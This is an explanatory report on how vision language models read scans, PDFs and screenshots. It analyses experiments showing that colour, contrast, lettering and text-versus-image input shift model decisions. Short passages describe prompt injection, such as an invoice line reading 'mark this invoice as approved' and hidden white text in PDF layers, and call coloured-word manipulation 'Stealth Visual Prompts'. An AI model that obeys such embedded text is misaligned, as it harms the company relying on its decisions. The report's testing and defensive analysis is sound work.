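# Reliability risks from vision language models in industrial decision-making systems that read documents and user interfaces

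## How a vision language model reads a page or a screen

A vision language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, it can read the total from a photo of an invoice. This is useful to businesses because much of what they handle arrives as pictures of text, such as scans, receipts, PDF pages and screenshots of software that has no other interface. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists document understanding and operating websites and programs as agents among the jobs these models already do. Software often acts on the model's answer by releasing a payment, moving a candidate up a list or clicking a button. A decision pipeline is the whole chain from the incoming document or screenshot, through the model, to an action or a recommendation.

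An image of text contains both the words and their presentation: colour, contrast, font, size, layout, position and image quality. A rendering is one particular image of a given text, so the same paragraph in black 12-point Arial and in grey 9-point Times has two renderings. A VLM may treat these differently, although a clerk would treat them alike. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (Ide, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) found that recolouring a few words could change some models' judgement of a sentence.

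"Industrial" here covers commercial decisions such as hiring, recommendation and payment, as well as plant and engineering paperwork. Ide and colleagues cite recruitment support and recommendation as motivation for their work, but describe no particular employer's or retailer's system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests in its guide *PDF support* using them to analyse financial reports, extract key information from legal documents and convert documents into structured data. Such a list shows what a seller expects customers to do, but it is weak evidence of how many firms make decisions from a model's reading without checking it, and Anthropic's *Vision* advises against using Claude without human oversight for tasks that require perfect precision.

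### From pixels to an action

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook introduction, describes a VLM as a function that takes an image and text and returns an output. Most published designs perform the steps of this computation in the same order.

If an image exceeds a limit on side length or total size, software shrinks it before passing it to the model. The vision encoder, the part of the VLM that turns images into numerical vectors for the language model, then divides the image into a grid of square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side. It flattens the pixel values of each patch into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix, which yields one vector per patch. A transformer, the kind of network that also underlies language models, then combines information across these vectors, so if an "m" is split between two patches, the vector for one half can also reflect the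 other half.

A small connecting network then turns the patch vectors into visual tokens, the vectors that the language model receives. Each token represents a small square of the image. In Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL models, the network compresses each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring patch vectors into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), a token covers 28 × 28 pixels in Qwen2.5-VL and 32 × 32 in Qwen3-VL, so an 896 × 896 image becomes 1,024 tokens in the older model and 784 in the newer. Other designs use a fixed number of tokens. Google's Gemma 3 averages the 4,096 patches of an 896 × 896 image down to 256 tokens, whether the image shows a logo or a page of contract terms (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 × 448 pixels. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026),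 the token count has varied with image size since Qwen2-VL.

The language model receives the visual tokens v together with the tokens of the written prompt q, and generates its answer one token t at a time:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | v, q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The same vectors carry a word's identity, colour and place on the page, and all three can change the probabilities of the answer. The procedure never replaces the image with a string of characters. Qwen3-VL also adds vectors from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, with the stated aim of preserving low-level as well as high-level visual information.

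In the last step, ordinary software parses the answer for a number, a label or a pair of coordinates and acts on it. Errors can enter here too. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that some Claude models receive a 1920 × 1080 screenshot shrunk to 1456 × 819 and return positions in the shrunken image. A button at (1700, 900) on the real screen is then at about (1289, 683), and a program that doesn't convert the coordinates back will click about 400 pixels too far to the left. This can happen even when the model's grounding (finding the place on a screen that an instruction refers to) is correct.

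### CLIP, an encoder that learned from captions

Many vision encoders were trained on images paired with captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example and the one researchers most often probe. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which map their inputs into a shared vector space. Li and colleagues explain that training pulls an image's vector towards its own caption's vector and pushes it away from the vectors of unrelated captions. After training, the closeness of an image vector and a text vector serves as a score for how well the image and text match.

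This objective does not reward the encoder for separating a printed word's meaning from its appearance. A caption might mention a sign's wording, its red colour, or how dangerous the scene looks, so an encoder that keeps all of this in one vector will match captions better. This also makes CLIP easy to experiment on, because a researcher can render the word "safe" in a dozen hues and measure whether its image vector moves towards the text vector for "dangerous".

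CLIP is only a stand-in for the models that companies buy. Qwen3-VL starts from a later image-and-text encoder, SigLIP-2. Li and colleagues describe the strongest model families of 2025 and 2026, including Gemini, Claude and GPT, as single networks that learn from text and images together, with little or no separate connector. A shift in CLIP's vectors therefore suggests how those systems might behave but does not demonstrate it. Ide and colleagues, who use CLIP as a stand-in, acknowledge the same limitation.

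### One A4 page, counted in tokens

An A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch measures about 1240 × 1754 pixels. With one visual token per 28 × 28 pixel patch, rounding up at the edges, it needs 45 × 63 = 2,835 tokens. A typographic point is 1/72 of an inch, so 10-point type is 10/72 × 150 ≈ 21 pixels high from the top of tall letters to the bottom of hanging ones, which is less than the height of one patch. A lower-case "e" is about 10 pixels high. Each token covers roughly one line of type and two or three letters, but the grid of patches is not aligned with the text, so many letters are split between two tokens.

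Halving the resolution to 75 dots per inch gives 620 × 877 pixels and 23 × 32 = 736 tokens, about a quarter of the original number. The type is then 10 pixels high and the "e" about 5. At that size, an "e" and a "c", or a 3 and an 8, differ by a pixel or two. If the page holds 3,000 characters, the average rises from about one character per token to about four.

Default settings apply part of this reduction automatically. The table shows how Anthropic's and OpenAI's published sizing rules affect the same page, sent as an image at 150 dots per inch.

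| Model | Size after resizing (pixels) | Height of 10-point type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1240 × 1754 | 21 pixels |
| Other Claude models | 924 × 1307 | 16 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default setting | 1240 × 1754 | 21 pixels |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, default setting | 768 × 1086 | 13 pixels |

Scanning at a higher resolution does not help with the older Claude models, because a page scanned at 300 dots per inch is still shrunk to the same 924 × 1307 pixels. Switching models, whether the company or its supplier does it, can therefore change how sharply every document is read, even though the documents stay the same. Developers can set Anthropic's API to reject an oversized image with an error. They cannot do this for PDF files, because Anthropic converts the pages to images itself, at dimensions the customer does not control.

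Text can remain readable when a page is encoded in fewer tokens, because a single vector contains many numbers and can encode several letters. Google's *Media resolution* gives 560 tokens as the default for a PDF page in Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, or five characters per token for the page above, and recommends that setting because quality "typically saturates" there. That claim covers standard documents, and Gemini also receives any machine-readable text in the PDF, so it is little evidence that the model can read a faint scan reliably.

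### Four ways to build the pipeline

How much the appearance of a page or screen can affect the decision depends on what the language model receives, and developers have four main options for that input. The text layer is the machine-readable characters stored in a file such as a PDF, as opposed to its pixels. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into characters.

| Design | What the language model receives | Presentation that can affect the decision |
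|---|---|---|
| Text layer only | Stored characters | Almost none, apart from the order in which the software extracts the text |
| OCR, then a language model | Recognised characters | Whatever causes recognition errors: blur, faint or tiny type, confusing layout |
| Pixels straight to a VLM | Visual tokens | All of it |
| Mixture | Visual tokens and stored characters | All of it, with a second copy of the words as a partial check |

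The text-layer design is unaffected by colour and font because it discards them. For the same reason, it extracts white letters on a white background like any other text, so the model may receive words that no human reader of the page would see. It cannot extract anything from a bare scan, which has no text layer.

With OCR, presentation acts only through the characters. Red type and black type lead to the same decision if both come out of the recogniser correctly, while a grey stamp across a figure may alter the figure. Layout is a frequent source of trouble, because the software must decide the order in which to read columns, boxes and tables. The Qwen team's recipe for preparing training data shows the usual division of labour: one model predicts the reading order and draws a box around each region, another recognises the contents of each box, and a program reassembles the pieces. (The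 recogniser in that case is itself a large VLM, so the border between OCR and the pixel design is less clean than the table suggests.)

Screenshots and photographs have no text layer, so the natural choice is to send their pixels straight to a VLM. The model then receives every element of their presentation.

For PDFs, the large vendors give the model both an image of each page and the text extracted from it. Anthropic does this, and OpenAI's *File inputs* and Google's *Document understanding* describe the same arrangement. If the file contains stored text, it helps protect against misreading small print. But the text and the image can disagree, either because the text layer is faulty or because someone deliberately made them differ, and the model then has to produce one answer from both.

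Whether a model receives page images or only text may depend on a file's format and length, even if nobody at the firm thought of these as design decisions. OpenAI's interface sends the model text and page images for a PDF but only text for a Word or PowerPoint file, so the model receives different input for the same CV depending on its format. Google's interface also converts every format except PDF to plain text, which loses the formatting. Anthropic says the Claude app sends both text and images for PDFs of up to 100 pages but only text for those of 101 to 1,000 pages, so adding a page to a 100-page tender would prevent the model from seeing any of its charts.

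### Style invariance

The property that a buyer of such a system would want has a short definition. Let s be a text, let r and r′ be two legible renderings of it, and let f be the pipeline, from image to decision, with its prompt and settings held fixed. The pipeline has style invariance if

f(r(s)) = f(r′(s))

for every such s, r and r′. In words, it gives the same output for every legible rendering of the same text, where the formatting carries no meaning. The last condition matters, since a struck-out clause in a contract is formatting too and ought to change the answer.

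"Legible" has to mean legible to a person with ordinary eyesight. If it meant legible to the model, any failure could be blamed on an illegible rendering, and the definition would be empty.

Testers measure a system's flip rate, the share of cases whose decision changes when only the presentation changes. For N texts, it is the number of texts s for which the decision under one rendering, f(r(s)), differs from the decision under another, f(r′(s)), divided by N. Many models choose their words partly at random, so a fair test also runs the same rendering twice and counts how often the decision changes anyway. Ide and colleagues avoid this randomness by using deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

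Flip rate measures invariance, so it is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy. A pipeline that rejects every invoice has a flip rate of zero, even though it rejects the valid ones too.

### Misreading, misjudging and obeying

When a decision does flip, the cause may be one of three failures, and they need different repairs.

The model may misread text, for example taking 1,800 for 1,300. Vendors' warnings mostly concern such errors. Anthropic cautions that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read and that Claude may make mistakes on low-quality, rotated or very small images. OpenAI also warns about small and rotated text, and says its models may have difficulty with graphs or text in which colours or line styles vary.

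A vision language model may also read words correctly but misjudge them. For example, it might accurately transcribe a product review containing both "excellent" and "terrible", yet judge the review differently depending on which word is green. An OCR benchmark would not reveal this problem because the transcription is correct.

A vision language model may also follow text that it should treat as data. If a supplier prints "mark this invoice as approved" at the foot of the page, the model should treat that sentence as part of the invoice's content. If it approves the invoice because of the sentence, it has treated the supplier's text as an instruction from the company using the model. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input material that the model treats as an instruction.

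A tester can help tell these apart by asking for a transcript as well as a decision. Wrong words in the transcript suggest misreading. If the words are right under both renderings but the decision still changes, misjudging is more likely, though a correct transcript does not prove that the model used those words when it decided. To check for obedience, the tester replaces the suspicious sentence with a harmless one of the same length and font, then runs the page again.

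Higher image resolution helps reduce misreading, but it doesn't stop a model from following instructions that appear in the page or screen it reads. It could even increase that risk by making an instruction in 4-point type legible to the model.

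## Coloured and faded words: the AIST experiments

Ide and colleagues at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) tested whether ordinary formatting can make a model misjudge a text. In experiments published in August 2026, they kept the words and layout of a text fixed, changed only the colour or contrast of some words, and recorded how the model's answer changed. They call such a change a Stealth Visual Prompt. A reader can see that a word is green, but would normally interpret the colour as decoration, not as an instruction.

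In the paper's opening illustration, the verdict on "The new system is excellent but has terrible design" changes when "excellent" turns green.

### The images, the colours and the models

Every test image is a white canvas of 800 × 600 pixels with text in the font Droid Sans. The team fixed the line breaks and word positions once for each text and reused them in every version, so a shifted line cannot explain a changed answer. There are three sets of texts:

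- **Short sentences.** A program built 100 sentences by inserting positive and negative words from a fixed list into neutral templates, so that praise and complaint are mixed together. Each sentence has 37 versions. One is all black. In the other 36, either the positive or the negative words take one of six hues (red, green, blue, yellow, cyan, magenta) at one of three intensities.
- **Long texts.** Another 100 texts have most of the positive words in one half and most of the negative words in the other. They come in the same 37 versions.
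- **Questions.** The team drew 100 questions from SQuAD, a public collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each image shows a question and up to 600 characters of the passage around the answer. Here the team varied contrast instead of colour.

The colours are darker than their names suggest. Intensity is the value of the active colour channels on a scale from 0 to 255, and the three levels are 34, 85 and 136. The strongest red is therefore a maroon, and in thin letters the weakest is hard to tell from black. Hues with the same channel value also don't look equally light. By the standard formula for luminance, the strongest green is about ten times as bright as the strongest blue, so a difference in results between two hues may be partly due to lightness. Ide and colleagues acknowledge that the hues differ in their distance from the white background.

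The AIST experiments tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024: Qwen2-VL, IDEFICS2, and two versions of LLaVA-1.6 built on the language models Mistral and Vicuna. Open models let other researchers repeat the tests with identical prompts and settings, but these four are two years older than what a company would buy today.

### Working the bias score

For the sentiment tests, the model had to answer POSITIVE, NEUTRAL or NEGATIVE. These labels score m = +1, 0 and −1. If ŷ(i, c) is the label for sentence i in colour condition c, the bias of that condition over N sentences is

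B(c) = (1/N) Σᵢ m(ŷ(i, c)) − (1/N) Σᵢ m(ŷ(i, black))

The measure is the average score with the colour minus the average score in plain black. The largest positive value for Qwen2-VL was +0.42, which over 100 sentences makes 42 net one-step changes. It could mean that 42 sentences moved from NEUTRAL to POSITIVE, that 21 moved from NEGATIVE to POSITIVE, or that more than 42 moved and some went the other way. The measure therefore shows that at least 21% of the labels changed, but it doesn't give the exact flip rate. A value of zero gives no minimum, because upward and downward changes cancel.

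| Model | Most positive shift | Most negative shift | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 | 0.90 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 | 0.52 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Each row gives the highest and lowest of 36 scores, which will differ even if colour has no systematic effect. Suppose that each recolouring shifted ten of the 100 sentences by one step, up or down at random. A single score would then typically differ from zero by √10/100, or about 0.03, and the gap between the highest and lowest of 36 independent scores would average about 4.2 times that, or 0.13. Noise of this size could account for both LLaVA results.

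The results for Qwen2-VL and IDEFICS2 do not look like random variation. Even if every one of the 100 sentences moved one step at random, the expected range across the 36 conditions would be only about 0.42. This is a rough guide, because the conditions share the same sentences and so aren't independent. Ide and colleagues also found that stronger colour tended to produce a larger shift in the same direction in these two models, which random variation would not do. The colour effect in short sentences therefore looks real in only two of the four models, and the abstract's statement that green positive words "consistently" push predictions upwards is too broad.

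As with the flip rate, a small range is no proof of robustness unless the model also labels accurately.

It's less clear why colour has this effect. The model may have learned from its training data to associate green with approval and red with warnings, so that it treats a green word as better and a red word as worse. The title, "Seeing Red, Thinking Bad", suggests this explanation. Colour may instead work as emphasis, with the model giving more weight to any word that stands out from the black text around it. Qwen2-VL's largest positive shifts came when the positive words were green or blue, and its largest negative shift came when the negative words were red. Emphasis would explain the direction of all these shifts, while association would explain the green and red results but gives little reason to expect the blue one. The design has no condition in which only neutral words are coloured,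 which would have helped to separate the effect of the colour itself from the effect of giving more weight to a positive or negative word.

If the model is responding to emphasis, bold type or underlining might sway it just as much, and a filter that turns all text black would not prevent that. It would also be less clear that the behaviour is a fault, since someone who prints only the praise in green may well want readers to dwell on it, and human readers might do so. Ide and colleagues assume that people treat the colour as decoration, but they did not show the images to people and compare their labels.

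Mixed sentences are also the easiest to shift. A review that praises and complains about equally has no obviously correct label, so a small influence can move it to an adjacent one. A shift of 0.42 on such sentences does not imply a similar shift on a plainly hostile review. The tests also leave out the uses that motivate the paper, since none of the images is a CV or a product page and no model ranks candidates or items.

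### Position in the long texts

When praise and complaint were in separate halves, the models largely based their label on only one half. Ide and colleagues call this primacy when the label matches the first half and recency when it matches the second.

| Model | Colour range, short | Colour range, long | Half that set the label | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.90 | 0.00 | Second | 100% |
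| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 0.00 | Second | 100% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 0.12 | 0.16 | First | 97% |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | First | 93% |

The paper's summary is that colour becomes secondary once a text has a clear structure. This describes Qwen2-VL well, since its colour range fell from the largest of the four to nothing. LLaVA-Mistral had almost no colour range to begin with. The range grew by half in IDEFICS2, from 0.52 to 0.78, and rose slightly in LLaVA-Vicuna. The summary therefore rests mainly on Qwen2-VL, and the model with the second-largest colour effect contradicts it.

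IDEFICS2's colour range of 0.78 is compatible with its following the first half in 93% of cases. A range of 0.78 over 100 texts could come from 39 texts that were POSITIVE under one colouring and NEGATIVE under another. If the 93% is an average over all 3,700 images, there are about 260 exceptions, enough to account for those reversals if they cluster in a few colourings. A high average therefore doesn't rule out a colour scheme that changes a large share of the decisions.

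Qwen2-VL's range of zero is not reassuring either, because the model labelled every long text by its second half. A writer who wanted a good label could get one by putting the praise last. Shuffling paragraphs alters the text itself, so it is not strictly a change of presentation, but a test suite that checked only colours would have given this model a perfect mark. Given LLaVA-Mistral's result, its steadiness under colour on the short sentences probably isn't a simple failure to read. If the set contains both orders, as its description implies, a model can follow the second half every time only by telling praise from complaint.

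### Hue in CLIP's vector space

To look for a cause inside the models, Ide and colleagues turned to CLIP. They rendered six single words ("warm", "cold", "safe", "dangerous", "good" and "bad"), swept the text colour through the colour wheel, and measured where each image vector fell along lines between opposed meanings. For the valence line, which runs from bad to good, the measurement amounts to

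v(I) = f(I) · (g("good") − g("bad"))

up to a scaling factor, where f(I) is the image's vector and g gives the vector of a text. A higher v means that the image lies nearer to "good". If hue had no effect on meaning, v would stay flat as the colour of a word changed.

On the valence line, the values for several words rose and fell together as the colour changed. They were higher near green (120° on the colour wheel) and dipped near blue (about 250°). Values on the line from happy to sad also changed clearly, while those for safety and temperature changed less.

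The green result matches Qwen2-VL's behaviour, but the blue result does not. Blue lettering on positive words was among the conditions that pushed Qwen2-VL furthest towards POSITIVE, yet pure blue, at 240°, is close to CLIP's low point for valence. If CLIP's geometry explained the labels, blue lettering should have made positive words less likely to be labelled POSITIVE. The LLaVA-1.6 models, which take their image vectors from a CLIP encoder, were also the two that hardly responded to colour, so a hue-dependent shift in the encoder is evidently not enough to change the final label.

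In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly CLIP's vectors represent colour. They borrowed the Stroop test from psychology, in which a person must name the ink colour of a word such as RED printed in blue. For 90 such mismatched images, they checked which of ten captions lay closest to the image vector. CLIP matched the written word correctly 97.8% of the time and the ink colour only 20% of the time. When they replaced the colour words with scrambled letters, about 78% of its answers matched the ink. So the vector does represent colour, but a meaningful word outweighs it.

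Teker and colleagues then edited the vectors by subtracting the component for one colour or word and adding the component for another. Editing the word moved the image closer to the target caption in every case, while editing the ink succeeded in about 37% of cases. The word components were also about twice as long as the ink components, which all pointed in nearly the same direction. These results are compatible with the AIST probe, which concerned a small drift in meaning rather than the naming of colours. They suggest that the signal from the word itself is much stronger than that drift, which makes hue alone less likely to overturn a clear verdict.

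Two of the AIST models also appear in the Stroop tests. LLaVA-Vicuna gave the ink colour alone in 54.4% of the mismatched cases. Qwen2-VL, the model most affected by colour in the sentiment tests, named the ink colour correctly in 60.0% of cases with a short instruction and in 31.1% with a longer one that told it to ignore the word. With other wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A colour can therefore influence a model that often fails to name it. This variation also casts some doubt on the size of the AIST effects, because Ide and colleagues used a fixed prompt throughout. If the prompt had asked for the same three labels in different words, Qwen2-VL's range might have been well above or below 0.90.

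### Faded text and decoys

In the question tests, the team rendered the passage in one of six greys, from nearly black (1 on the 0-to-255 scale) to nearly white (240). In some images they also printed a single phrase in full black. This phrase was either the correct answer or a decoy, the word in the passage whose CLIP vector was most similar to that of the correct answer. If the model is guided more by salience (how much an element stands out from its surroundings) than by meaning, the decoy should appear in its answers.

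They scored answers in two ways. The F1 score measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, by combining the share of the model's words that are right with the share of the right words that the model gave. The Induced Error Rate is the share of answers that contain the decoy:

IER = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[dᵢ ⊂ âᵢ]

where dᵢ is the decoy for question i, âᵢ is the model's answer, and the bracket counts 1 when the answer contains the decoy and 0 otherwise. In the table, F1 is an average over all six greys.

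| Model | F1, no highlight | F1, answer in black | F1, decoy in black | IER at grey 1 | IER at grey 128 | IER at grey 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.745 | 0.828 | 0.738 | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.052 | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.055 | 19% | 20% | 25% |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 27% | 24% | 27% |

Ide and colleagues conclude that lower contrast makes some models rely on whatever stands out. Their results give this limited support. Three of the models could hardly answer the questions with or without a decoy, so a new kind of error matters little for them. Only Qwen2-VL could do the task, and highlighting the decoy reduced its F1 by 0.007. That figure is an average over six greys, so the loss might be larger on the palest text, but the model's decoy rate there was still only 6%.

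The decoy rates should also be compared with a baseline. At grey 1, the passage and the decoy are practically the same colour, yet IDEFICS2 still gave the decoy in 24% of its answers. Fading the passage to grey 240 raised that rate by 12 percentage points. The increase was 6 points for LLaVA-Vicuna, 2 for Qwen2-VL and zero for LLaVA-Mistral. Only these increases can be attributed to contrast, and they are far smaller than the headline figure of 36%.

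Long answers might account for some of the baseline. If the correct answer has two words and the model recites 80 words of the passage, including those two, one word in 40 is correct and F1 is 0.049, close to the three low scores in the table. Such an answer would also have a good chance of containing the decoy. Ide and colleagues may be right to attribute the low scores to limited reading, but F1 and IER cannot distinguish a model that chose the wrong word from one that copied a long stretch of the passage.

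Most of the increase in IDEFICS2's decoy rate also occurs with text that a human would struggle to read. The rate rose by only 3 points between grey 1 and grey 128. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard for websites, set a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. On a white background, grey 128 has a ratio of about 3.9 to 1, grey 192 about 1.8 to 1, and grey 240 about 1.1 to 1. Text at grey 240 is barely legible, so a changed answer there is weak evidence against style invariance.

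The result for highlighted answers may be more useful. When the team printed the correct phrase in black, Qwen2-VL's F1 rose from 0.745 to 0.828, a gain more than ten times as large as the loss from a highlighted decoy. Highlighting seems to help this model find the right answer without making it accept a phrase that doesn't fit the question. On invoices, this would mean that a bold total is easier to extract than a pale one and that a bold subtotal is only a modest danger, but that inference extrapolates from one model's results on Wikipedia passages.

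In a simpler test, the team asked each model to transcribe single words at different sizes and contrasts, with half marks for a partial match. As the words faded, accuracy dropped abruptly over a narrow band of contrast, and the position of the band depended on the model and the type size. Because the task was only transcription, these were errors of reading rather than judgement. A scanner setting that lightens every page slightly could therefore cause no extra misreadings with one model and many with another.

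Ide and colleagues propose three safeguards but did not test them: restyling text to a standard look before inference, comparing the model's answer with text from OCR, and adding style-invariance checks to evaluations.

### Plain and decorative lettering

The AIST team did not ask its models to transcribe the coloured sentences, so misreading could in principle explain part of the sentiment shift. *Revealing the Impact of Visual Text Style on Attribute-based Descriptions* (Wang, Larson and Zhao, 2026) ruled out misreading in a related experiment by first discarding the misread images.

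The AIST researchers rendered the names of cat and dog breeds on blank backgrounds in two styles. The plain style used eight sans-serif fonts in black, and the decorative style used eight script and cursive fonts in black, red, blue, green or purple. They asked two models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and GPT-4o-mini, to name the breed, and discarded every image that either model got wrong. This left 32 breeds with 36 images in each style. They then asked for adjectives that describe the breed, using five wordings of the request and five repeats of each, which produced 900 lists per breed, style and model. The lists should match across styles because the breed is the same.

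To compare them, Wang and colleagues used the total variation distance. If P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of word w among all the adjectives in the two styles, the distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_w |P(w) − Q(w)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no word in common. If "loyal" fell from 30% to 20%, "small" rose from 20% to 30% and nothing else changed, it would be 0.1.

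The difference between the styles was statistically significant for every breed and both models (p < 0.001). These p-values are probably too low. The test counts the five repeats as separate observations, but they add little information because the team ran the models at temperature 0, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. A comparison between individual fonts is more convincing. For both models, two fonts from different styles produced more dissimilar adjectives, on average, than two fonts from the same style. If the differences came only from ordinary variation between fonts, a plain and a decorative font should have differed no more than two fonts of the same style.

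The effect was large enough to change Qwen2.5-VL-3B's three most frequent adjectives for 13 of the 32 breeds. In five of those cases, one style gave a physical adjective where the other gave one about temperament. For example, plain lettering gave "small" for the Pug and "strong" for the Maine Coon, where decorative lettering gave "playful" and "gentle". Wang and colleagues suggest that decorative lettering may make the model favour words about temperament, but say that this needs more work. The physical word went with the plain style in four of the five cases, but if both directions were equally likely, at least four would go that way nearly one time in five.

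Both sets of adjectives may be accurate, since pugs are small and playful, and the team did not grade the descriptions for accuracy. The experiment also changes lettering and colour together, so it cannot show which of them matters. It adds to the AIST results by showing that style can affect a model's judgement even after the model has named the word correctly, including in a commercial model. GPT-4o-mini appeared less sensitive than the other model tested.

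### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the AIST tests on models released in 2026. The closest check on models newer than AIST's four is the benchmark in *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025), for which van Sprang, Samson and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They rendered 1,085 multiple-choice exam questions in several fonts and resolutions, and also rendered each question once in one of six colours. To separate the effect of colour from misreading, they compared accuracy only on questions that the model had transcribed correctly.

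Most models did better with coloured text than with black, and several gained more than 5% in relative terms from red or yellow lettering. Each colour covered only about 180 questions, so for a model that gets 80% of them right, a 5% gain is about seven more correct answers. The result still indicates that colour can affect the answers of models newer than those AIST used, even when they read the text correctly. It provides little evidence about sentiment bias, because van Sprang and colleagues coloured the whole question rather than selected words, and the correct answer to each question did not depend on colour. Tests on web agents have found no consistent response to text colour.

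Findings on the effect of lettering differ. In the same benchmark, most models' accuracy varied by less than 2 percentage points between an ordinary, a typewriter and a cursive font. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that most of the models it tested lost noticeably more accuracy, compared with the same questions supplied as typed text, when the type was very small or in Brush lettering. Both benchmarks used questions with fixed answers. An open request for adjectives, like the one about dog breeds, can more easily reveal a slight effect of the lettering.

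The AIST prompt asked for a label, whereas current models often reason step by step before they answer, which might reduce the colour effect. ColorBench tests models by recolouring pictures and repeating the question. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's robustness score on this test from 46.2% to 69.9%, according to The Decoder's *researchers introduce colorbench to test color understanding in vision language models*. However, the test used pictures rather than coloured words, and a score of 69.9% means that many answers still changed with the colour. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) disputes that recent gains on colour benchmarks reflect real control over conflicting cues. It found that current models again failed to separate a colour word from its ink when the question appeared inside the image, next to the conflicting word.

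## The same question as text and as an image

The experiments on colour and lettering compared one image of a text with another. A company also has to decide whether to send a document to the model as characters or as pixels, and that choice alone can change the answer. The modality gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between content given as text and the same content given as an image:

gap = accuracy from text − accuracy from the image

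If a model solves 90 of 100 problems given as text but only 70 when the same problems are given as images, the gap is 20 percentage points. A negative gap means the model does better with images.

A firm that compares only accuracy on text and images can miss changes in answers that cancel out, as with the bias score in the colour tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, van Sprang and colleagues found that the open model InternVL3-14B got 82.9% right from text and 83.0% from images. Yet for 18% of the questions, its answer was not the same across text, an image and a mixture of the two.

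### Five ways to pose a problem

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested seven models on seven benchmarks. For five of the benchmarks they drew the text in black on a white canvas of 1280 × 720 pixels, and for the other two they used real pages. They posed the questions in up to five ways:

- Text: the model receives the question and the instructions as typed characters.
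- Image: the model receives one picture containing both the question and the instructions, and nothing else.
- Typed instruction plus image: the question is in the picture and the instruction is in the prompt. This is closest to ordinary business use, where a developer writes a prompt and attaches a page.
- One pass: the prompt tells the model to transcribe the picture and then solve the problem, all in a single response.
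- Two passes: the model first transcribes the picture and does nothing else. The program then sends the transcript back to the same model as a new typed question.

The two-pass format separates reading from solving. If a model fails on the image but succeeds on its own transcript, it was able to read the words in the image.

GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems in words, produced the widest differences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

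| Model | Text | Image | Typed instruction plus image | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 18.0 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
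| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when the problem was given as an image instead of text, and InternVL3-8B lost 35, while GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B lost none. Gaps on MMLU were mostly smaller. Five of the seven models lost 8 points or fewer, Pixtral-12B gained 5, and InternVL3-8B lost 26.

Misreading can't explain many of the results in this table. Qwen2.5-VL-32B could evidently read the problems in the pictures, because it solved 94.9% of them when the picture also contained the instruction. It solved 4.5% when the problem was still in the picture but the instruction was in the prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 30.7% from the image and 94.8% from its own transcript of the image.

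### Transcribing first

Three of the open models scored more than 45 points higher when they transcribed the image in a separate pass than when they answered from the image directly. InternVL3-8B did better from its transcript (87.9%) than from the original typed problem (78.0%). A transcript cannot contain more information than the original, so the extra 9.9 points must come from something else, such as different wording in the second prompt. The typed and image formats also differ in wording. In an MMLU example from the appendix, only the typed version includes an instruction to respond with just the letter of the answer.

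GPT-5.2 lost 28 points with the same two-pass method. It solved 96.5% of the problems directly from the image, so it could read them, and the loss must have arisen somewhere between the transcript and the second answer. Sun and colleagues do not explain the loss. On ARC, a set of school science questions, five of the seven models lost about 20 points or more when they worked from their transcripts instead of the image. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, three models scored zero, probably because their transcripts dropped the indentation that Python depends on.

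The one-pass results look more like a formatting failure than a reading failure. ARC questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, but InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B scored 0.0% in one pass. Poor reading would not push scores that far below chance, but they would fall that far if the models stopped after the transcript or gave answers in a form the scoring program rejected.

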